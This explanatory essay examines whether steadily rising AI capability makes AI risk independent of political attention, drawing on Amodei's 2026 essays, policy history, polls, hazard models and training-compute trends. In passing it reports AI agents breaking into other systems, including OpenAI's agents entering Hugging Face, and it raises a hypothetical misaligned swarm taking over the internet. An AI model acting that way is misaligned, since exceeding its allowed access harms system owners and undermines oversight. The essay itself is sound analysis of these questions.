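# Whether Smooth Exponential AI Capability Trends Make Risk Independent of Policy Attention

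## The claim and the political swings it answers

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. On 26 January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay about the dangers of AI. Most of it concerns what advanced AI might do to the world and how people might prevent the worst of it, but an early remark about politics raises the separate question of whether the danger from AI depends at all on how much attention governments give it.

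Amodei writes that worry about AI risk peaked in 2023 and 2024, that some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent, and that a backlash followed. By 2025 and 2026, he says, the opportunity in AI, rather than the risk, was driving many political decisions. He regrets the swing because "the technology itself doesn't care about what is fashionable", and because he thinks the world is "considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023".

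A few pages later, Amodei writes that every few months the public decides either that AI has hit a wall or that some breakthrough is about to change everything, while behind these swings there has been a "smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities". Together, the two statements suggest an argument, which he never lays out in one place, that capability rises steadily whatever the political mood and that danger rises with it.

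On a modest reading, this means only that the level of danger depends on the technology and its safeguards, so a fall in attention does not show that danger has fallen. On a strong reading, danger would follow the same path whether attention were high or low. Amodei spends much of the essay asking governments to act, which would be odd if he believed the strong reading.

Amodei sees the danger as coming from "powerful AI", his term for a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at perhaps 10 to 100 times human speed. Such a system might turn on people, help a terrorist, or give a state or a company the means to seize power. It might also wreck the labour market or change the world faster than institutions can cope with. Amodei thought powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away.

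The essay contains little evidence for the smooth increase, since Amodei says the timing of powerful AI deserves its own essay. He writes that by January 2026 some of the strongest engineers he had met were handing almost all their coding to AI, which three years earlier had struggled with elementary school arithmetic and could barely write a line of code. He also cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which had recently judged that Claude Opus 4.5 could do about four hours of human work with 50% reliability.

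He hedges more than his quotable lines suggest. He writes that AI may not advance anywhere near as fast as he imagines, and that some or all of the risks may never materialise. It is "not certain" that the exponential will continue, he says, though he adds that it has a decade-long track record. He also expects the trend to bend upwards, because AI already writes much of Anthropic's code and so speeds up work on the next models. This expectation is slightly at odds with describing the trend as "smooth".

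Amodei has a commercial interest in this claim, because Anthropic sells access to its models and investors would like to hear that those models will keep improving. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, relayed a Reuters report on the leaked prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing. In the prospectus, the company laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

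Anthropic also lobbies on the rules that govern it. By Amodei's account, it has pushed hard for controls on exports of advanced chips, which would hold back Chinese competitors, and for what he calls judicious regulation. Regulation can also work against Anthropic's interests. Amodei notes that the transparency laws SB 53 and RAISE exempt companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, so the burden falls on Anthropic and other large firms. Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* quotes his admission that it is "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to name AI companies as a source of risk.

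A commercial motive does not make a trend false, and outsiders can check most of the trends that matter here. They cannot check his claim that he can "feel the pace" from watching five years of progress inside Anthropic, so that part of the case deserves less weight.

### The terms behind "smooth" and "exponential"

Developers train a modern AI model by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers until the model predicts its training data well. *Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given date. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare models.

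A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Its *doubling time* is how long it takes to double. A quantity that starts at N and doubles every d years reaches N × 2^(t/d) after t years.

Readers learn little from the word "exponential" unless they also know what is doubling and how quickly. Something that doubles every six months is multiplied by 64 in three years, while something that doubles every year is multiplied by only 8. Both curves are smooth exponentials, but a politician who lost interest in 2023 and returned to the subject in 2026 would find a very different situation in the first case than in the second.

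A *scaling law* is a formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size and the amount of compute and data used to train it. Researchers fit the formula to the results of many training runs. Typically, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by about the same fraction. If that fraction were 10%, raising compute a thousandfold in three tenfold steps would reduce the error from 1.00 to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.73. This regularity makes the relation useful for planning, but exponential growth in compute produces only a steady decline in the error.

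These laws were fitted to prediction error, but Amodei, who with his co-founders was among the first to document them, describes them much more broadly. He says more compute and more training tasks make AI systems predictably better at "essentially every cognitive skill we are able to measure". A system that predicts the next word more accurately can't necessarily design a drug or break into a bank, and how regularly better prediction leads to such abilities is an empirical question.

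### From Bletchley to Paris, and part of the way back

The wave of concern that Amodei looks back on began in the spring of 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter that asked AI laboratories to stop training anything stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for six months or more. In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In a poll of 1,001 American voters that July, 70% agreed with the statement, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

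Governments moved within months. In July the Biden administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from seven American companies. Some included third-party oversight, but O'Brien and Miller of the Associated Press pointed out that they lacked detail on who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. In October President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which introduced reporting requirements for advanced models. Days later the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park to address existential risks from AI. The United States and Britain set up the first AI safety institutes that November. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Japan, Canada, the European Union and others pledged to create more, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025).

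Signs of resistance had already appeared in 2024, when California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed largely at catastrophic risks.

The change in policy came with the new US administration. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the dates. In January 2025 President Trump revoked Biden's order, and on 23 January he signed "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". On 11 February, at a summit in Paris whose title replaced Bletchley's "Safety" with "Action", the United States and Britain declined to endorse a declaration on inclusive and ethical AI that 60 countries had signed. In July the White House released an AI Action Plan on innovation, infrastructure and diplomacy. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

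Amodei's description of the pendulum is fair for the White House, but it fits less well elsewhere in 2025. On 1 July the Senate removed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a spending bill. A month later the European Union's obligations for general-purpose models took effect, including risk assessments for models with systemic risk. On 29 September Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to disclose their safety protocols and report incidents. Deheap's *Proposed AI and cybersecurity legislation* (2025) lists a Senate bill, introduced the same day, to create an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program in the Department of Energy. Binding rules on catastrophic risk thus arrived in the year when political attention had supposedly moved on, partly because laws take longer to make than political attention takes to shift.

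Even in Washington, some observers saw renewed interest in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work. Transformer's 2025 commentary *Washington is waking up to AGI* compared the moment with the spring of 2023 and found the new interest "more grounded, more action-oriented, and more durable", though the writer acknowledged that this might be wishful thinking.

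The return to risk became clearer in 2026. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), posted by Rep. Min's office, said that a congressional subcommittee's April roundtable on AI's potential "took a turn toward the existential". Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill for a federal moratorium on new AI data centres. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that by September OpenAI was lobbying Congress for mandatory national safety requirements and urging members to act at once. In the meantime, several companies had disclosed that their models had got into other people's computer systems, including OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

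On 29 September 2026, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. An executive order of the same day requires federal agencies to use "super intelligence", Trump's new name for AI. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and Amodei (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

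The Accord sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well it is aligned, during training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should also keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
- A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
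- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that repairs happen.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out common standards.

The Accord's measures are voluntary. It creates no new regulatory requirements, though it leaves open that the measures may one day become law. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. The Accord may not change much in practice. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the six companies had already adopted several of the practices and that existing guardrails do not always hold. Amodei, by then the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development, signed the Accord and told reporters it was only "a start", Basu reported.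 Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished.

The Accord closely resembles the July 2023 commitments in form. Two presidents with opposite rhetoric on AI risk each asked the leading companies for promises about safety and outside checks, and neither appointed anyone to enforce them. Politicians' rhetoric changed more than their demands on these companies.

The European Union had already gone further. Its legal obligations for providers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 and, according to Stanford HAI, include risk assessments, transparency disclosures and mitigation measures.

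### Whether attention fell at all

Amodei says that opportunity displaced risk in political decisions, not that people stopped talking about AI. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments and found that attention to AI rose between 2023 and 2026. American state legislatures passed 150 AI-related laws in 2025, up from fewer than ten in 2020.

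There are longer series on public opinion. In *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, McClain and Park (2026) report answers to a question the Pew Research Center has asked every year since 2021 about whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. Gallup (2026) has asked whether AI does more harm than good. In April 2023, the polling firm YouGov asked the question closest to Amodei's subject, which was how concerned people are that AI will cause the end of the human race. YouGov (2023) repeated it that November, and YouGov (2025) compares the answers from March and June 2025. The table shows these series beside two counts from legislatures, with a dash for each year without a figure.

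| Measure | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses at AI-related hearings in the US Congress (Stanford HAI) | 131 | – | 102 | – |
| Mentions of AI in legislative proceedings, 75 countries (Stanford HAI) | 1,557 | 1,889 | – | – |
| US adults more concerned than excited about AI (McClain and Park) | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| US adults who think AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
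| US adults very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 46% (April), 43% (November) | – | 37% (March), 43% (June) | – |

Congress heard 18 witnesses on AI in 2022, the year before the alarm, and more than five times as many in 2025, the year of "opportunity." The 2025 count was 22% lower than the 2023 count, but that fall reversed only part of the earlier rise. Pew's series rose from 38% to 52% between 2022 and 2023 and has hardly moved since.

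The Gallup and YouGov figures do show a dip. Fear of extinction dropped nine points between April 2023 and March 2025, then rose six points by June, more than half a year before Amodei's essay appeared. The June poll had a margin of error of about four points, so it only suggests a recovery. These figures are consistent with Amodei's remark in a footnote that the public, unlike policymakers, seems very concerned about AI risks.

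Voters can worry about AI without putting pressure on politicians. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, in which 27% thought human extinction from AI was likely but 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A government can therefore drop the subject of catastrophe without much fear of how voters will react, which may be how policy swung so far while opinion moved so little.

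Legislators' statements about catastrophe are harder to track because none of the legislative counts separates talk of extinction or lost control from talk of deepfakes, chips or school homework. Among mentions of what to do about AI at work, Chueri and Törnberg classify 55.2% as enablement and investment and 21.8% as regulation and restriction. That is a tilt towards opportunity, but the figures cover only work and don't measure attention to catastrophe.

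*What Washington Says About AGI* is more directly relevant. Its author had Claude research every member of Congress and a second model score their statements. About 20 members appeared to take artificial general intelligence seriously, and the search found no substantial quotation about AI for 151. The author warns that the scores are noisy. The exercise also covers only a single moment, so it cannot show a decline in attention.

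We also can't safely assume that interest in everyday harms pushed out interest in catastrophic ones. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examined the opposite worry, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and found that attention to present harms had held steady or even grown alongside such talk. The case that catastrophic risk lost ground among policymakers in 2025 therefore rests on what governments did, especially the US government's revoked order, refusal in Paris and Action Plan. Those actions are decent evidence about one very important government, but only weak evidence about politics in general.

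Amodei's remark about fashion also implies, though he does not pursue the point, that high attention in 2023 was no more proof of high danger than low attention is of low danger. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) sceptically examines recent versions of the argument that AI agents will seek power, disputes them, and holds that policy interest on such a scale needs an equally strong argument to support it. Someone persuaded by that would see the shift in 2025 as a correction rather than a lapse. Amodei partly agrees about the earlier period, since he thinks some of the most vocal people called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He disagrees with the sceptics about what the technology has done since.

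## What it would mean for risk to be independent of policy attention

On both readings, political attention is a poor measure of the danger from AI, but only the strong reading includes the claim that attention has no effect on that danger.

Suppose an asteroid is on course for Earth at a time when nobody can deflect one. The chance of a collision is the same whether governments debate it daily or never hear of it. Both readings hold for the collision itself, though people with a warning could still store food or leave the coast. The strong reading weakens once people learn to move asteroids. In September 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small moon of an asteroid, and shortened its orbit by about half an hour.

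For an epidemic, the modest reading is true but the strong reading is false. Losing interest in a virus doesn't stop it. But when people worry about it, they stay at home, accept vaccines and vote to fund hospitals, so fewer of them fall ill.

Attention can lower risk decades later, as it did with the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production. Most people stopped thinking about ozone long ago, but the layer is slowly recovering because the treaty is still in force. Comparing only today's attention with today's danger would miss this effect, so the strong reading has to cover past as well as present attention.

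### Attention, policy and policy that works

Attention can fail to reduce danger because it produces no policy. Voters may think extinction likely and still rank other issues higher, as the 2026 survey of registered voters found. Attention can also produce a policy that misses the danger. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that laws drafted in 2023 or 2024 ran a high risk of imposing pointless paperwork while overlooking the main sources of harm. He says Anthropic had seen the same problem in its own voluntary rules. He expects that when a list of safety requirements is rigid, requirements that matter very little can easily take up 95% of the effort.

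Policy can also arrive after attention has shifted elsewhere, as California's SB 53 and the European Union's obligations did in 2025. Companies can also add safeguards that no government asked for.

It is therefore quite possible that policy attention in 2023 achieved little but that a good law would achieve a great deal. If attention produced only weak laws, people have learned something about legislatures but much less about what a strong law would do.

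### Four premises

Written out in full, the strong argument runs:

1. AI capability has grown smoothly and exponentially.
2. It will go on doing so.
3. The growth does not respond to policy.
4. Risk follows capability, whatever safeguards exist.

Therefore danger will follow the same path whatever politicians attend to.

Attention can change risk by changing capability or by changing safeguards. Roughly, then:

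effect of attention on risk = (effect of attention on capability × effect of capability on risk) + (effect of attention on safeguards × effect of safeguards on risk)

The first product is zero if growth does not respond to policy, and the second is zero if safeguards make no difference to risk. If both are zero, the strong reading follows. The sum does not include the shape of the capability curve. The second product would also be zero on a weaker claim about safeguards, that they work but politics has no influence on them because companies decide everything.

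A trend can grow smoothly and still respond to policy. World output of CFCs grew roughly exponentially through the 1950s and 1960s, and governments later cut it almost to zero. Independence from policy does not require smoothness either, since volcanoes erupt at irregular intervals and policy cannot influence them. A smooth trend does provide a forecast. If capability keeps rising and safeguards lag behind, danger rises, which is enough to support Amodei's statement that the world was closer to real danger in 2026 than in 2023.

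A better argument from smoothness to the strong reading is that if attention varied widely and the capability trend never changed, perhaps attention can't change it. The record from 2023 to 2026 seems to fit, since attention to risk fell, at least in the White House, while capability rose.

But nobody tried strong policy in those years. By Amodei's account, safety advocates, including Anthropic, pushed mainly for transparency laws, export controls on chips and data collection on jobs. "These are not enough", he writes, though they felt like all that was possible. Those years therefore provide little evidence about what strong policy would do.

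The record would also look much the same if attention did restrain AI. If political pressure slows developers down, capability should rise when the pressure eases. Danger also attracts attention, which makes the two hard to compare. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that policymakers had become "unusually open to forward-looking actions", and gave as a main reason Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability had alarmed governments. When a leap in capability causes concern, the two rise together even if the concern later does some good. Because there is only one history, nobody can observe what 2026 would have been like under stricter rules.

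### A toy model of hazard and safeguards

We can calculate how much risk depends on safeguards by using the *hazard*, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of a hazard of 1% a month for a year. The monthly hazards add up to a cumulative hazard of 0.12, so the probability of a catastrophe within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%.

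Suppose that hazard without safeguards doubles every d months and that safeguards remove a fraction s of it. After t months the hazard is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d) × (1 − s)

where H₀ is the unprotected hazard at the start. If the safeguards arrive all at once and never improve, hazard falls on that day and then climbs at the old rate. It is back where it was after d × log₂(1/(1 − s)) months.

A 90% cut divides hazard by ten, which takes log₂(10), or about 3.3, doublings to undo. If a hazard of 1% a month doubles every four months, safeguards that remove 90% of it bring it down to 0.1%, and it returns to 1% about 13 months later. The table gives the delay for other cuts. METR has estimated doubling times of roughly four and seven months for the length of tasks that AI can complete, but hazard may well grow at a different rate.

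| Share of hazard removed | Doublings needed to undo the cut | Delay if hazard doubles every 4 months | Delay if hazard doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 90% | 3.3 | 13 months | 23 months |
| 99% | 6.6 | 27 months | 47 months |
| 99.9% | 10.0 | 40 months | 70 months |

Fixed safeguards, however good, delay the risk without changing the slope of the curve. That delay can still be very valuable, especially if people use it to build the next safeguard.

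The long-run path changes only if safeguards keep improving or hazard grows more slowly. Suppose the share of hazard that safeguards let through halves every h months. The remaining hazard then grows as 2^(t/d − t/h). It falls if h is shorter than d and rises, though more slowly than before, if h is longer. For example, if hazard doubles every four months and the share let through halves every six, the remaining hazard doubles only once a year. Slower growth in capability can have a similar effect. If it lengthened hazard's doubling time from four months to eight, hazard would grow eightfold over two years instead of 64-fold.

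Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built a much more detailed model along the same lines, in which safety research adds to a stock of knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later AI model. The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering. At full speed, AI that beats top experts at almost every mental task arrives 18 months later. By then the hazard without protection is about 57 times the monthly ceiling set by Gan's hypothetical regulator. To meet that ceiling, safety research must halve the hazard about 5.8 times. Even if a company devotes all its computing power to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17 months.

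In a companion paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a year of safety research multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by about 0.36. In the toy model, that would not quite stop the hazard from rising. A hazard that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold in a year, and multiplying that by 0.36 leaves it about a fifth higher than it started. With a four-month doubling time, it would nearly triple in a year despite the research. The research would keep the hazard constant only if the doubling time were about eight months.

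Of these papers, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) comes closest to directly testing the claim that risk follows capability regardless of safeguards. It moves computing power from paying customers to safety research and leaves capability research unchanged. Every capability arrives on the same date as before, but the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%.

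None of these figures is a measurement. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan says nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces hazard. The model also assumes that safety research works, so it can't be evidence for that. It does show that risk could change even if the capability path is fixed.

Slowing down AI development would not necessarily reduce risk. Gan follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in separating *state hazard*, the danger of having a model of a given capability in the world, from *step hazard*, the danger of moving to a stronger one. Slower development spreads the same steps over more months, so step hazard is unchanged and state hazard has longer to accumulate. The extra months reduce risk only if safety knowledge grows enough in the meantime. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) argue more generally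 in *Existential Risk and Growth* that if a risky technology already exists, faster development can lower the total risk by bringing solutions sooner and by making people rich enough to pay for safety. These arguments give little support to the strong reading, because they imply that the pace of development can raise or lower risk.

The toy model's weakest assumption is that hazard grows exponentially, since hazard need not be proportional to any benchmark. In one scenario in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the danger of extinction rises with the logarithm of economic consumption, so exponential growth in consumption raises the hazard only linearly. Suppose that, similarly, each doubling of some AI capability score added one unit of hazard. After ten doublings the hazard is ten units. A 90% cut brings it down to one, and it does not return to ten until the hundredth doubling. At four months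 per doubling, the return takes 30 years, compared with 13 months in the exponential version.

Hazard could also stay near zero until models gain a particular ability, and then jump. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did little economic damage. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, worries that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If he is right, a modest rise in test scores could increase the damage from minor to hundreds of billions of dollars. It would be hard to predict from a smooth capability curve where that jump would occur.

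### Which reading Amodei holds

In January 2026 Amodei accepted most of the premise that growth does not respond to policy. He wrote that the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for AI is simple, that other companies would build the technology nearly as fast, and that authoritarian states would carry on if democracies stopped. He saw room only for "a slight moderation", in which controls on chip exports could hold autocracies back for a few years and democracies could use that lead to build AI more carefully.

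Even at his most fatalistic about the pace of AI, he thought that safeguards make a difference and that the danger depends on what people do. In the same essay, he wrote that people can overcome the risks if they act decisively and carefully, and that "our odds are good".

Amodei's critics noticed the fatalism more than the hope. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, put the passage on slowing down under the heading "Oh Well Back To Racing" and complained that Amodei did not discuss building the capacity to slow down later. The two disagree about how much action the danger calls for, but both reject the strong reading. The blogger argues that if AI doesn't end in catastrophe, it will be because people acted wisely and stopped it.

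By September Amodei had changed his mind about pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* he asks companies to slow capability growth so that risk prevention has time to keep up. His reasons are that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, as it took on more of the work of building its successors, and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a misaligned swarm might do. In an interview that month he called the exponential growth of AI a "warning sign that we need to slow down" (CBS News, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI*, 2026). Someone who accepted the strong reading could not draw that conclusion from exponential growth, because they would think slowing down was either impossible or useless.

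Amodei still thinks that a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. Models were too weak then to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling stronger ones. He says today's models are extremely useful for such research, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In the toy model, this means a month of safety work now removes much more hazard than it did in 2023.

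If so, the fall in attention after 2023 did less harm than the same fall would do now. It probably still did some harm. In June, Amodei complained that governments' early actions were at least a year behind AI's progress, and governments that had stayed interested might have acted sooner.

Amodei (2026) made his clearest statement in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he writes that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it" and by the societies that govern it. He rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He says the risk that someone uses a model to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and tests, and the risk that people lose control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they are willing to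 hold it back.

This is the modest reading, and he has held it all year. He still calls a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, but between January and November he changed his mind about how much slowing was possible. He also has a stake in this reading. He says the belief that careful builders can reduce the risk led to Anthropic's founding, and if the strong reading were true, the company would have lost its stated reason to exist.

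### The best case for the strong reading

Hardly anyone defends the strong reading as a whole, but some writers defend pieces of it.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) are the boldest advocates of the premise that policy does not affect growth. In *The future of AI is already written*, they argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order "regardless of what choices we make now". They run a company that aims to automate all work, and the essay ends by inviting engineers to apply. Even they concede that delay and regulation may be possible, and they do not argue that the danger is fixed. Drago objects in *Technocalvinism* that they narrow their claim to technologies with a decisive advantage, and that the claim cannot be refuted if the only test of a decisive advantage is whether people went on to build the technology. Their concession about delay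 weakens the strong reading more than Drago's objection does, because even a delay changes how the danger develops over time.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, offer a more surprising argument for the premise about safeguards. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk. The chalk will help her climb higher, so she will fall further. They suggest that safety measures may likewise postpone the first serious AI failure until systems are more powerful and the failure is worse. The argument assumes that a failure is bound to come, that a later failure does more damage, and that safety measures delay failure.

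A critic can deny that failure is certain. The philosophers reply that avoiding it would require safety to improve faster than danger grows, which is also the toy model's condition for a falling hazard, and they doubt that it can. Safety depends on fallible people and devices, and each step towards perfection is harder than the last, just as it is harder to hit the centre of a bullseye than the board. In the toy model, going from 90% to 99% gains as much time as going from zero to 90%. If every such step also takes far more effort than the one before, safeguards will eventually fall behind.

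This argument is a serious reason to doubt that safeguards can keep up forever. But it doesn't support the strong reading, because it implies that more safety work prompted by political attention would increase the danger. Cappelen and colleagues present it as apparently sound reasoning that leads to an implausible conclusion. They discuss several ways to avoid that conclusion, such as limiting the damage from a failure or learning from it, and all of these give governments something to do.

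Competition offers a better explanation of how risk could be independent of policy attention. Modeling Cooperation, a group that models technology races, describes in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* a future in which researchers achieve a breakthrough in AI safety but, some years later, the systems that companies deploy are "just as risky as they were before". GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, adds in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* that this could happen even if the breakthrough reduced performance only slightly and everyone knew how to use it. Just as drivers with better brakes may drive faster, a developer in a race can respond to easier safety by pushing for more performance.

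The strongest version of the argument combines these points. It holds that rivals keep capability growing whatever any single government does, that developers use the gains from publicly motivated safety research to move faster, and that legislation takes years and so arrives after the models it was meant for. Risk would then follow much the same path whether policy attention was high or low. This could happen even if safeguards work, as long as competition cancels out the risk reduction they provide.

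It requires the race to go on as before, however, and governments can change the race. If a law held every leading developer to the same limit on risk, instead of only giving them better tools, they could not trade the gain in safety for speed. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that risk in their model depends on market structure, resource constraints and institutions as well as on technical factors. In many plausible scenarios, competition could cancel part of what safeguards achieve, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if it cancelled exactly all of it at every level of political attention.

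## How fast training compute has grown and what limits it

Much of the case for a smooth exponential rests on training compute, because researchers can estimate arithmetic operations more easily than they can measure what a model can do. The figures usually quoted come from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute with a public database of thousands of AI models. According to its *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all, and the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year.

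The doubling time follows from the yearly factor. If compute grows fivefold in 12 months, it doubles in

12 × log 2 / log 5 = 5.2 months

Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for growth in training compute is 4 to 6 times a year, which corresponds to doubling times of 6.0 to 4.6 months. Over five years, growth of 4 times a year compounds to about 1,000-fold, and growth of 6 times a year to nearly 8,000-fold.

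### Where the estimate comes from

Epoch AI estimates the training compute of each model, keeps the models that were among the largest at release, and plots the logarithm of their compute against their release dates. Exponential growth appears as a straight line, and its slope gives the yearly growth factor. In a 2024 study of models that were among the ten largest at release, Epoch AI compared a straight line with a line that bends, a line with a jump, and a curve that keeps steepening.

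Growth in frontier training compute slowed around 2018, to about 4.2 times a year, and a trend with this slowdown fits the data better than a constant growth rate. Epoch AI suggests that developers at first ran small experiments on hardware that could do much more, then had to build large dedicated clusters beyond about 10^22 FLOP, but it is not confident in this explanation. Including the game-playing systems AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero in the sample lowers the recent rate to 3.3 times a year. Training compute for language models grew much faster than for the rest of the field until around mid-2020, when it caught up, and then settled at about 5 times a year. The popular figure therefore covers a period that starts just after a slowdown. Growth has been steady since, but extending the earlier frontier trend would have produced too high a forecast.

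Epoch AI also checked the trend against famous models. GPT-3 (May 2020) took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Growth of 4 times a year would raise that to 1 × 10^25 by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and growth of 5 times a year would raise it to 3 × 10^25. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25. This fits the trend well, but the test isn't independent because GPT-4 was one of the models used to calculate the growth rate.

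OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute, and most of its rivals don't disclose theirs either. Data on closed frontier models have been thin since early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The largest training run that Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, compute rose about 1,700-fold in just over five years, or 4.3-fold a year, which is near the low end of Epoch AI's interval. For later models, the claim of fivefold growth a year rests mainly on indirect evidence about chips and money.

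### More chips, longer runs and better chips

A developer can raise training compute by using more chips, running them for longer or buying faster ones. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each of these for the period since 2018. The ranges in the table run from the 10th to the 90th percentile.

| Source of growth | Factor per year | Range | Approximate share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69 | 1.50–1.91 | 40% |
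| Longer training runs | 1.53 | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41 | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |

Multiplying these factors gives training compute growth of 3.6x a year. Epoch AI directly measures 4.2x a year for the same period and attributes the difference to missing data, because its dataset lacks the chip count for some models and the length of the training run for others.

Most of the growth comes from higher spending. If compute grows 5 times a year and its cost grows 3.5 times, a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much training compute as it did the year before. That is close to the 49% yearly gain in chip performance per dollar that Epoch AI finds since 2023. *Trends in AI* also shows that these gains are uneven, with performance per dollar barely moving until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times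 as much as its P100 did in 2016 and is roughly 200 times as powerful.

Training costs have probably begun to grow faster. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimated that they had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and projected that the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027.

### What more compute does to a model's error

In 2022 a team at DeepMind published a scaling law that gives a model's average error in predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one:

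L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the error that remains no matter how much compute is used, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms make up the *reducible error*, which shrinks as the model and its training data grow.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed part of the DeepMind data from a published chart and got a noticeably different answer. The DeepMind team's fitting program had stopped too early, as one of its lead authors later confirmed. The corrected formula is

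L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

Training takes about 6 × N × D operations. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on less text or a smaller one on more, and the error is lowest at about 20 tokens per parameter. If developers always choose the best split, the reducible error follows a power law in training compute C:

reducible error = k × C^(−0.178)

where k is a constant and the exponent comes from αβ/(α + β). Ten times the compute cuts the reducible error by about a third. Halving it takes about 49 times the compute.

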